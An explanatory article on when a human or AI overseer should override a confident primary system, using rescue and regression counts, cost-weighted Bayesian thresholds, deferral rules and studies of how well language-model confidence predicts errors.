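# When an overseer should override a confident primary system

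## What is a corrective overseer, and how is an override scored?

A corrective overseer is a person or computer system that may replace or stop a decision that a primary system has already made. The primary system is an AI model, a panel of models or a person whose decision stands unless the overseer intervenes. An override is an intervention that changes the primary's decision. Some overrides fix an error, but others undo a correct decision, so adding an overseer can make results worse.

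*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for human oversight, notes that automation researchers have worked on this problem for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. With AI, the overseer, the party it oversees, or both may now be machines.

### Three pairings

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), the primary system was a commercial AI that read mammograms and drew boxes around suspicious areas. A radiologist, acting as the overseer, then went through the same images with the boxes in view and could confirm them, dismiss them or add new ones.

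A model can also check a clinician's work. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of such a tool in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and deliver much of Kenya's primary care, typed up their consultations while a large language model (an AI system trained on text) read the notes and raised an alert when something looked wrong.

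AI models can also check other models' work. In an experiment from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten AI models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of AI-written code, half of which were wrong. Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct code. If a rejection blocks the change, a lenient reviewer lets most errors through and a strict one blocks about half of the correct code.

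### What counts as an override

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles a human can have in an automated process. A gate must contribute before anything happens, as when a computer carries out a suggestion only after someone approves it. A switch can redirect a process that would otherwise run without human input, as when the computer allows a short time for a veto and then proceeds. Baum and Laux call only the switch corrective. The radiologist in the mammography study is a gate, because the screening result isn't final until she gives her verdict. Her overrides can still be scored if we treat the first reading as the decision that would have stood.

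Flagging is weaker than overriding because the primary still decides, though a flag may lead it to change its decision. The Kenyan tool shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician must view before continuing. OpenAI says the tool leaves every action to the clinician. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts judged that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%.

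One prescription-checking system in a Shanghai hospital has responses that range from flagging a prescription to overriding the doctor. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 123,914 prescriptions that broke the software's rules, in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. When the software only reminded the doctor, 0.99% of the prescriptions were stopped. The rate was 54.2% when it required either a revision or a written reason, and 96.91% when it blocked the prescription unless it was revised. Blocking applied to only 3,427 prescriptions, so the rates also reflect which rules the hospital chose to enforce.

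A pause leaves a decision open, but it becomes an override if the decision then changes or the time to act passes. The EU's AI Act lists power over a single output separately from power over the whole system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text of July 2026, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and also to bring the system to a safe halt. Delay can also cause harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) summarises a 2010 trial of software that made it nearly impossible for doctors to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that raises the risk of severe bleeding. The software reduced these prescriptions, but the investigators ended the trial early because several patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

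Abstention and deferral come earlier than an override, before any decision stands. A model abstains when it answers "I don't know". Deferral is a rule that passes a case to another decision-maker. *GLiDE* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the model's user sets a confidence threshold, accepts the answers that reach it and sends the rest elsewhere. Coverage is the share of cases the model keeps, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. If a model keeps 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 35 of those wrong, its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 5%. Neither figure measures how well the other 300 cases are handled, which depends on who or what receives them. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), research on deferral usually models the skill of a human expert who takes over, whereas a system that abstains may fall back on an automated default.

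Hospital research uses "override" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean that a clinician dismisses an alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that the rates can exceed 90%. In this report's terms, the clinician is the primary and the alert system is the overseer, so a dismissed alert is not an override because it leaves the clinician's decision unchanged.

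### Confidence, calibration and unanimity

An overseer usually has some sign of how sure the primary is before it intervenes. Confidence is the probability that a decision is right, either stated by the primary or computed from its outputs. Calibration is how closely confidence matches how often the primary is right. If a well-calibrated system makes 200 decisions with 90% confidence, about 180 of them are right.

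Confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help identify errors. A system that reports 80% confidence on every question and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Confidence helps identify errors only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured this in AI overseers that accept or reject recommendations. The average confidence of gemma-3-27b was 91.3 out of 100 when it correctly accepted a recommendation and 75.6 when it wrongly rejected one. For qwen3-next-80b, the averages were 94.9 and 94.4. A rule that disregards low-confidence rejections would catch many of the first model's wrong rejections but hardly any of the second's.

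Panels give a different sign, unanimity, which means that all members of a panel, or all of one model's answers to a repeated question, agree. A pivotal case is a panel decision that one changed vote could reverse, such as a three-to-two split among five members. Unanimity is weaker evidence when systems have correlated errors, meaning that they are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. If two systems are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of cases. If both are wrong on 6% instead, their agreement is much weaker evidence that their answer is right.

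The override threshold is the level of evidence against the primary's decision at which the overseer overrides it. A lower threshold produces more overrides. To judge where to set it, we have to count the outcomes of those overrides.

### Counting rescues and regressions

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, supply the accounting in their study of AI checkers. A rescue is an override that turns a wrong decision into a right one. A regression turns a right decision into a wrong one. Take N cases, in which the overseer makes O overrides, among them R rescues and D regressions. The change in accuracy is then

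ΔA = (R − D) / N

and, as long as O is not zero, the same quantity is

ΔA = (O / N) × (R / O − D / O)

The factor O/N is the override rate, the share of all cases in which the overseer overrides. R/O is the fraction of overrides that rescue, and D/O is the fraction that regress. An overseer can therefore achieve a small gain by overriding rarely but rescuing much more often than it regresses, or by overriding often and rescuing only slightly more often than it regresses.

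The two fractions don't always add up to one, because an override may replace one wrong answer with another. Such an override adds nothing to R or D, so it doesn't change the number of cases the pair gets right, which is C + R − D if the primary was right on C cases. These overrides still raise the override rate, and they matter in practice where one wrong answer does more harm than another. They cannot occur in a yes-or-no decision, since the only alternative to a wrong answer is the right one.

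The mammography study provides a worked example. Its table of outcomes covers 1,760 double readings, in which the first reader was sometimes the AI and sometimes another radiologist. The second readers changed 281 results, with 213 rescues and 68 regressions, so accuracy rose by 145/1,760, or 8.2 percentage points. The rescues were 193 cleared false alarms and 20 cancers that the first reader had missed. The regressions were 55 new false alarms and 13 dismissed cancers that the first reader had marked. False alarms therefore account for 138 of the net gain of 145. These counts serve better as an illustration than as a measurement, because they imply 84% agreement between readers, while Sossavi and colleagues report 86.6% elsewhere.

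A net figure can hide a good deal more than that. Take two invented overseers who each watch the same primary system over 1,000 cases, of which it gets 800 right:

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 30 | 200 |
| Rescues | 22 | 100 |
| Regressions | 2 | 80 |
| Wrong-to-wrong changes | 6 | 20 |
| Override rate | 3% | 20% |
| Rescue fraction | 73% | 50% |
| Regression fraction | 7% | 40% |
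| Change in accuracy | +2 points | +2 points |

Both overseers raise accuracy from 80% to 82%, but overseer B spoils 80 decisions that were right, forty times as many as overseer A. If these are patients, 80 people come to harm who would have been safe without an overseer. B's gain is also a small difference between many rescues and many regressions, so it would vanish if a fifth of the rescues failed. A remains worth having until one regression does as much harm as eleven rescues prevent. For B, the limit is 1.25 rescues. Ma and Zhang report a mild case of this, in which two settings of one checker brought similar gains but only one of them spoiled any right answers.

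Counting overrides can mislead unless rescues are separated from regressions. *When Does Test-Time Physical Diagnosis Pay?* (2026) calls these "corrections" and "destructions", and scores rules that may switch an automated choice between two candidates for a physical task. One broad rule switched 234 of 1,440 choices, 188 of which had been right. Even if the other 46 switches were all corrections, accuracy fell by almost ten points. Another rule raised accuracy from 0.91 to 0.95, but it relied on whether each candidate had failed once fully executed. No overseer could know that when choosing, and a fair score gives the overseer only the information it would have at that point.

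The Shanghai figures have a related limit, because they count the prescriptions the software stopped, and the software's own rules defined which ones were faulty. When pharmacists tightened a dosage rule for one nasal spray, the number of prescriptions for it that broke the rules rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May 2024. The interception rate alone does not measure how many of the stopped prescriptions would have done harm, so it cannot separate rescues from regressions.

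### Three comparisons

The change in accuracy is the difference between the accuracy of the primary and overseer together and that of the primary alone. An overseer should have the power to override only if it improves accuracy, but this minimum requirement is easy to meet when the primary is weak.

The pair should also do better than the overseer alone. In the invented example, both pairs reach 82%. If either overseer would score 85% by deciding every case itself, pairing it with the primary loses three points, and it makes sense to drop the primary. This comparison is not always possible. For example, a code reviewer that can only accept or reject has no solution of its own to score, and a senior doctor may not have time to see every patient.

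The full test compares the pair with whichever party does better alone. It matters most when someone is choosing what to build and could install either party by itself. Gaube and colleagues call passing this test synergy and rank it as the most demanding aim of oversight, above both taking over when the AI fails and detecting its errors. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) would accept a looser standard for doctors who oversee AI, under which the pair must either beat the AI alone or do no worse than the unassisted human.

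The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In the mammography study, the AI alone was right on 74.0% of readings, and adding a second reader raised this to 80.8%. Radiologists who read first, without help, averaged 84.5%. They were not the same people as the second readers, so their score only approximates how the overseer would do alone, but it suggests that the hospital had a better option than pairing the AI with a second reader.

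The same reversal appears across a large body of experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where researchers also tested the AI alone, the combinations fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of the two working alone. Many of these experiments concern joint work rather than oversight, and the effects vary widely, so the averages do not predict how a given overseer will perform. But they do show that we can't safely assume a pair beats both parties because it beats one.

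Some pairs outperform both of their members. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made stock-ordering decisions with advice from a language model, which worked from a conventional algorithm's recommendation. Averaged over three test scenarios, the team scored 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of the human and the language model when each used the algorithm without the other.

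## When does overriding pay in theory?

When an overseer and a primary system disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Whether to override depends on which is more likely to be right and how harmful each possible mistake would be. The overseer's overall record is not enough to determine which is more likely to be right, because disagreements are not a random sample of cases.

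### Two options and equal costs

Suppose the primary states a calibrated confidence p, and the overseer works out her own answer, which is right with probability q. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she is right with probability q whether or not the primary is. A disagreement can then arise in two ways. Either the primary is right and the overseer wrong, which has probability p(1 − q), or the primary is wrong and the overseer right, which has probability (1 − p)q. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, divides the first of these by their sum:

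P(primary right | they disagree) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

Suppose an overseer who is right 90% of the time reviews 1,000 decisions that the primary makes with 95% confidence. The primary gets 950 right and 50 wrong. The overseer disputes 45 of the 50 wrong decisions, but she also disputes 95 of the 950 right ones. The primary is therefore right in 95 of their 140 disagreements, or 68%. Although the overseer is usually right, the primary makes so few errors that her wrong disputes outnumber her correct ones.

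The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence. Each row covers 1,000 decisions. The overseer is still right 90% of the time and overrides whenever she disagrees.

| Primary's confidence | Disagreements | Rescues | Regressions | Primary right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 260 | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 90% | 180 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 95% | 140 | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 99% | 108 | 9 | 99 | 92% |

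If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps on average when (1 − p)q is larger than p(1 − q), which simplifies to q > p. This is because an overseer who overrides at every disagreement always determines the final answer, so accuracy changes from p to q. On the decisions with 99% confidence, this overseer would lower accuracy from 99% to 90%.

The same logic extends to several overseers. Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* shows that when independent judges choose between two options that are equally likely at the outset, the best group decision is a weighted vote in which a judge with accuracy p gets a weight proportional to log[p/(1 − p)]. A primary with 95% accuracy gets a weight of 2.94 and an overseer with 90% accuracy gets 2.20, so one such overseer cannot outvote the primary, but two who agree can. If the primary's accuracy is 99%, its weight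 is 4.60, which exceeds the two overseers' combined weight of 4.39.

### Unequal costs

Mistakes seldom cost the same. The general principle, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states for automated classifiers, is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost given the probabilities. Let L be the harm from leaving an error in place and S the harm from spoiling a right decision. Overriding a disagreement then pays when

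(1 − p) × q × L > p × (1 − q) × S

or, with the terms rearranged, when

p/(1 − p) < [q/(1 − q)] × (L/S)

The left side is the odds that the primary is correct, before the overseer gives its judgment. If leaving an error in place is ten times as harmful as spoiling a correct decision, and the overseer is correct 90% of the time, the right side is 9 × 10 = 90. Overriding therefore reduces expected harm when confidence is 95% (odds of 19) but increases it when confidence is 99% (odds of 99). The break-even confidence is 98.9%. In the terms of the table, 45 rescues at 95% confidence prevent 450 units of harm, and 95 regressions add 95. At 99%, nine rescues prevent 90 units, and 99 regressions add 99.

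At 95%, the overseer should override even though about two in three of her overrides will be wrong, so a low success rate does not prove that an overseer intervenes too often.

The cost ratio usually depends on which answer the primary gave, so the overseer needs a different confidence threshold for each answer. If an AI clears a mammogram, leaving its error in place means a missed cancer, while a mistaken override means a false alarm. If the AI marks a cancer, the two harms swap, so a ratio of 10 becomes 1/10. The right side of the inequality then drops to 0.9, and the overseer should leave the mark in place whenever the AI's confidence is above 47%.

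Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) worked through a case of this kind in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. Their software predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon, and an expert can review any day's prediction. They set illustrative costs of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If the reviewer never errs, a prediction of safe water should go to review once its risk of error exceeds 1%, and a prediction of warm water once its risk exceeds 33%.

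An override is worthwhile only if it avoids more harm than it causes. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting an expert is justified when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. In the 95% case above, an override avoids 2.5 units of harm on average, so it isn't worthwhile if intervening does more harm than that, for instance through delay. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, also account for failed attempts to intervene. In their model of a person taking control from an autonomous system, which they tried out on a drone holding its altitude, the expected advantage of human control must be at least the loss from the takeover divided by the probability that the takeover succeeds. If the takeover causes a loss of two units and works half the time, the advantage must be at least four units.

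### More than two options

With more than two options, the parties can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose there are five possible answers and each party's errors are spread evenly across the four wrong ones. In 1,000 decisions at 95% confidence, the same overseer still makes 45 rescues and 95 regressions, but she also replaces about four wrong answers with other wrong answers. These replacements don't change the number of rescues or regressions, so if all errors are equally bad, the condition for overriding is still q > p.

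Errors seldom fall so evenly, and then it matters which alternative the overseer proposes. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, analyse a formula from Kerrigan and colleagues for this situation. It starts from the primary's probability for each answer y and multiplies it by how often the overseer gives her answer h when y is true:

P(y is true | overseer answers h) ∝ P(overseer answers h | y is true) × P(y is true, according to the primary)

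The sign ∝ means that the results have to be rescaled to add up to one. Say an AI gives 60% to diagnosis A, 38% to B and 2% to C, and a doctor who is right 90% of the time divides her errors equally between the other two. If she answers B, its probability rises to 92% and she should override. If she answers C, its probability rises to only 27%, below A's 45%, so she should not. Her accuracy is the same in both cases, but the AI gave C a much lower probability than B.

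### Chow's rule and learning to defer

C. K. Chow, who worked on pattern recognition, began the formal study of when a machine should give up a decision. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to his 1957 paper, and his *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for a system that may abstain, or "reject" a case. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, answering with confidence p carries an average penalty of 1 − p. The system should therefore reject when 1 − p is greater than c, that is, when its confidence is below 1 − c.

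*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2 in a yes-or-no problem. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. The exact figure above 80% doesn't matter, since 88% and 96% both lead to yes. The rule therefore only needs each probability to be on the correct side of the thresholds, which is a weaker requirement than full calibration.

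Chow's rule doesn't account for the overseer's skill, because a rejection carries the same penalty c whoever takes the case next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this constant with the loss the next decision-maker would incur, and called the result learning to defer. They proved that rejection with a constant penalty is the special case in which that decision-maker does equally well on every case. Their example is a melanoma-detection model that is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide them itself despite its low confidence.

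Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved the best rule for any number of options when all errors cost the same:

defer case x if P(expert is right | x) ≥ the highest probability of any answer, given x

If consulting the expert carries a fee, doing so is justified only if the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by at least the fee divided by the loss from one error. This is the same comparison of q with p, except that q is now specific to the individual case.

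Using an overseer's accuracy on each type of case, instead of her average, makes a large difference. Suppose she is right 90% of the time overall, with 99% accuracy on routine cases, which are 70% of the total, and 69% on the rest. Based on her average, she should never override a primary with 95% confidence unless the costs are unequal. Based on her accuracy by type, she should override whenever they disagree on a routine case, because the primary is right in only 16% of those disagreements, and never on the other cases, where it is right in 90%. This raises accuracy on routine cases from 95% to 99% and leaves accuracy on the rest unchanged.

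Yu and colleagues state the corresponding test for a whole group of cases. Handing the group to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on it than the model is. For the river days their rule selected, they predicted that the reviewer would need to be more than 93.05% accurate. When they varied the reviewer's accuracy, then, as predicted, a reviewer who was right 95% of the time improved the predictions, but one who was still right 90% of the time made them worse.

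Estimating an expert's accuracy case by case requires records of her decisions, which are expensive to collect. The usual training methods query every available expert on every training example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) matched their accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries by choosing which experts to query on which examples.

Deferral also loses information, because the system decides who will answer before it hears from the expert and then uses that party's answer unchanged. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that even the best deferral rule can therefore fall short. For example, a model may have a patient's vital signs and a doctor the patient's spoken history, and a diagnosis based on both could be better than either party's own. An overseer who sees the primary system's answer and confidence before acting can at least weigh them against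 what she knows.

### The broken leg

An overseer can't be more accurate than a well-calibrated primary on the same case if she has only the information the primary has and the primary makes the best possible use of it. Her disagreement then adds nothing, and the probability that the primary is right remains p. As Nalisnick and colleagues point out, a person can outperform the best possible predictor only by having information that the predictor lacks.

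A single fact can outweigh a confident and perfectly calibrated forecast if it is decisive enough and the forecast has not already used it. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gives the classic example. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the forecast, however good the equation's record, because the equation has no term for broken legs. In Bayesian terms, the odds start at nine to one that he will go. If a fresh fracture is a thousand times as common among people who stay at home as among those who go out, the odds become about 111 to one against.

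Private information of this sort is a reason to let the overseer start the intervention rather than leave the primary to ask for help. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of a group of cases that all look alike to it. A doctor knows the patient's history in half of these cases, and she is right on 99% of those and 75% of the rest. A deferral rule that can't tell the two kinds apart can use only her average accuracy of 87%, so it leaves every case with the AI and accuracy stays at 90%. If the doctor steps in herself whenever she knows the history, accuracy rises to 94.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove more generally that a deferral rule without access to the hidden fact cannot match one that has it, unless the fact never changes which party is the better choice. However, letting the doctor decide when to step in requires her to look at every case.

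The broken-leg argument applies only when the exception is real. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 decisions made at 95% confidence involve a hidden fact that makes the primary wrong, and that the overseer notices all ten. She also imagines a decisive exception in 40 other cases, and the primary is right in about 38 of those. If she overrides all 50 decisions, she corrects about 12 errors and introduces about 38. If correcting an error matters as much as introducing one, she breaks even only when her imagined exceptions are about as rare as the real ones.

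### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumed that the primary's confidence is calibrated. If the primary is overconfident, the rule produces too few overrides. Suppose that decisions with a stated confidence of 99% are right only 97% of the time. A thousand of them contain 30 errors, of which our overseer would correct 27 while spoiling 97 right decisions. If missing an error is ten times as bad as spoiling a right decision, she should override, although she should not if the stated 99% were accurate. Underconfidence leads to too many overrides.

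Small errors in p matter most near certainty, where the odds rise steeply and where unequal costs push the threshold. Yu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the risk that each river prediction was wrong. The model ranked the errors slightly better than the software's own confidence did, but using its estimates led to a cost of 0.567 per day, compared with 0.416 under Chow's rule. The estimates had to be accurate around a threshold of 1%, and the model had learned from only 1,195 days. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class gives a better balance between errors and rejections.

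Confidence is also a poor guide to unfamiliar cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, separates ambiguity, where a familiar kind of case could go either way, from novelty, where the case is unlike the training data. A model may be highly confident about a novel case without good grounds. Yu and colleagues dealt with this by setting the risk of error to at least 50% for any day outside the range of the training data. At ten other river stations, this safeguard flagged every day, so every prediction went to review. Reviewing every prediction gave the lowest loss at eight of the ten, but only with a reviewer who made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

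The estimate of the overseer's q can be wrong too, and if it is too high, she will override too often. Her stated confidence may not be a substitute for a track record. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the qwen overseer was about 94% confident even when it was wrong. Using that figure as q would have let it overrule a primary that was right 90% of the time.

A lack of independence is harder to make up for than a lack of calibration. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) covers yes-or-no questions where the parties are calibrated but nobody knows how their errors are related. It shows that any fixed rule for turning their stated probabilities into one answer will in some settings do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule practically always follows the same party. This applies to averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and trusting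 the most confident party. A calibrated party's 95% confidence is accurate over all the cases where it states 95%, but it may be far off in those where the other party disagrees. The one exception is a calibrated party that is completely certain, like the doctor who knows about the broken leg. Otherwise, a guarantee requires independent errors or data on how both parties' answers relate to the outcomes.

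Shared errors strengthen the case for whichever party is more accurate. At 95% confidence and with independent errors, the primary and our overseer are both wrong in five of 1,000 cases. If they are both wrong in 30 instead, while each keeps the same overall accuracy, rescues fall from 45 to 20 and regressions from 95 to 70, so the primary is right in 78% of disagreements rather than 68%. At 80% confidence, where the overseer is more accurate, increasing the cases where both are wrong from 20 to 60 lowers the primary's share from 31% to 22%. Shared errors don't easily outweigh a large difference in harm, however. At 95% confidence, if a missed rescue is ten times as bad as a regression, overriding is still worthwhile until the overseer shares about 45 of the primary's 50 errors.

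Shared information also causes a problem when a formula merges the two answers, because the formula counts the same evidence twice and its result is overconfident. Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this with an image classifier and labels from 145 people who had seen the same pictures. They varied the classifier's calibration by adjusting its confidence, and the best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. In a second experiment, the classifier was given photographs of skin lesions, while a simulated human had only the patient's age, sex and the site of the lesion. In that experiment, the best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination.

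The last assumption was that the overseer knows how bad each outcome is. Overstating the harm of leaving errors in place leads to too many overrides, as does ignoring the downsides of the intervention itself. How precise these estimates must be depends on the primary's confidence. At 99%, our overseer's break-even ratio is 11, so someone who puts the ratio at 10 should leave the decision alone and someone who puts it at 12 should override. At 95%, the break-even ratio is only 2.1, so someone who thinks a missed error is five times as bad as a spoiled decision would override, and so would someone who thinks it is fifty times as bad.

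## What does the primary's confidence tell the overseer?

The rules for overriding assume the overseer knows the probability that the primary is right. In practice, she often has only the primary's own confidence to estimate it from, and if she can't look at every case, she also uses that confidence to choose which ones to review. How well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones varies widely between systems and tasks.

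### Error against coverage

Selective prediction means acting on a system's most confident decisions and holding back the rest. We can test how well this works by ranking past cases by confidence and calculating the error rate for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Plotting these error rates against coverage, the share of cases acted on, gives the risk–coverage curve. If confidence is informative, the error rate starts low and rises as less confident cases are added; otherwise, the curve is flat. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under the curve as a popular one-number summary, and a smaller area is better.

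In a small example from *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a language model answered 100 test questions by a vote among four attempts and got 62 right. A simple statistical model then gave each answer a confidence score based on seven signals, such as how much the attempts agreed and how long they were.

| Answers acted on | Wrong | Error rate | Errors left for review | Accuracy of the newly added answers |
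|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 3 | 6% | 35 | 94% |
| Top 75 | 22 | 29% | 16 | 24% |
| All 100 | 38 | 38% | 0 | 36% |

An overseer with time for 50 reviews should check the 50 least confident answers, which contain 35 of the 38 errors. If she has time for only 25, the confidence ranking doesn't help her choose among those 50, because the 25 least confident contain 16 errors and the other 25 contain 19. With numbers this small, that reversal may be due to chance.

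### When a confidence gate helps at every threshold

In selective prediction, raising the confidence threshold should make the remaining decisions more accurate. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Ronald Doku proves that this holds at every threshold on the condition that no band of confidence is more accurate, on average, than all the cases above it combined.

The proof is short. Take a threshold t₁ and a higher one t₂. Let A(t) be the accuracy of all cases at or above t, B the accuracy in the band between the two thresholds, and w the share of the cases above t₁ that also lie above t₂. Then

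A(t₁) = w × A(t₂) + (1 − w) × B

The weighted average is higher than A(t₂) only when B is, so moving from t₁ to the stricter gate t₂ lowers accuracy in that case and no other. In the table, the top 75 answers combine 50 that were 94% accurate with 25 that were 24% accurate, so their overall accuracy is 2/3 × 94% + 1/3 × 24% ≈ 71%.

The condition doesn't require a perfect ranking. The bottom 25 answers in the table were more accurate than the 25 just above them, but less accurate than the top 75 as a whole, so the gate still improved at each step. The condition also doesn't require calibration, since adding ten points to every confidence leaves the order unchanged. Calibration matters when the overseer sets the threshold from the losses assigned to different outcomes, as in Chow's rule.

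Doku found that accuracy rose with confidence when his software assigned 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, to 12 care pathways. Accuracy increased from each confidence band to the next, from 23% where confidence was below 0.30 to 94% where it was above 0.82. However, setting a confidence threshold excluded most assignments. Those that met a threshold of 0.6 were 86% accurate but made up only 8% of the total. Those that met a threshold of 0.95 were 98.6% accurate and made up 0.9%.

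The results were mixed on MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings. The software predicted how users would rate films and used the number of ratings it had already seen as its confidence. For new users, it counted the ratings of the film. To predict later ratings from earlier ones, it used the user's count or the film's count, whichever was smaller. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square error, in stars) for the predictions that remained.

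| Least confident predictions dropped | Error, new users | Error, later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.027 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 |

With new users, the uncertainty comes from missing data, which a count of ratings measures directly. Over time, tastes also change, but a change in taste does not reduce the number of old ratings. Dropping a quarter of the later predictions therefore left a larger error than acting on all of them. The differences are small, and Doku shows the failure under drift only on this data set, so the result shows that a gate can increase error but not how often this happens.

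### How well language models rank their own answers

There are three common ways to get a confidence from a language model. We can ask it for a number, compute one from the probabilities it gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. The usual measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

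*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tests three open models that write out long reasoning before answering. The table gives the average AUROC over the three models for six of the 17 tasks.

| Task | Stated confidence, one answer | Agreement, eight answers | Both combined, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.792 | 0.835 | 0.865 |
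| Mathematics | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.855 |
| Chemistry | 0.780 | 0.781 | 0.837 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.664 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| History | 0.636 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Law | 0.574 | 0.668 | 0.654 |

Stated confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones fairly well in engineering but barely at all in law, so a threshold that works for one may be useless for the other. Sampling two answers to each question and averaging stated confidence with the agreement between them usually beat using either signal alone with eight answers, though not in law or competition mathematics. This requires a second complete run of the model on every question.

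Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) report a much weaker signal in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*. On 700 multiple-choice questions, they computed confidence from the token probabilities of the model's closing statement, "The correct answer: X". Confidence had an AUROC of 0.57, and its correlation with correctness was 0.07, not significantly different from zero. It averaged 93.5% and never fell below 75%.

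Part of that narrow range may come from the formula, which averages over the whole statement although only the final letter carries the answer. If a model gives the four fixed tokens a probability of 100% but its chosen letter only 50%, the formula still returns 87%. The averaging can't explain the poor ranking, because it would leave the answers in the same order. Li and colleagues suggest that a model becomes highly confident through its own reasoning. They didn't test agreement between samples, and Del and colleagues got better results, so the 0.57 may not apply to every signal from a reasoning model.

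The best signal also differs between models. With Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence, which was at its maximum for 97.7% of answers. A measure based on token probabilities reached 0.701, and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, reached 0.805. The token probabilities and internal activity therefore contained information about the model's errors that its stated confidence left out. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence was the stronger signal in two other models on 100 trivia questions. It reached 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three further samples reached 0.765 and 0.790. Those figures rest on 17 errors in all. Even in these models, rewording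 the request for a confidence rating without changing its meaning moved 4–9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

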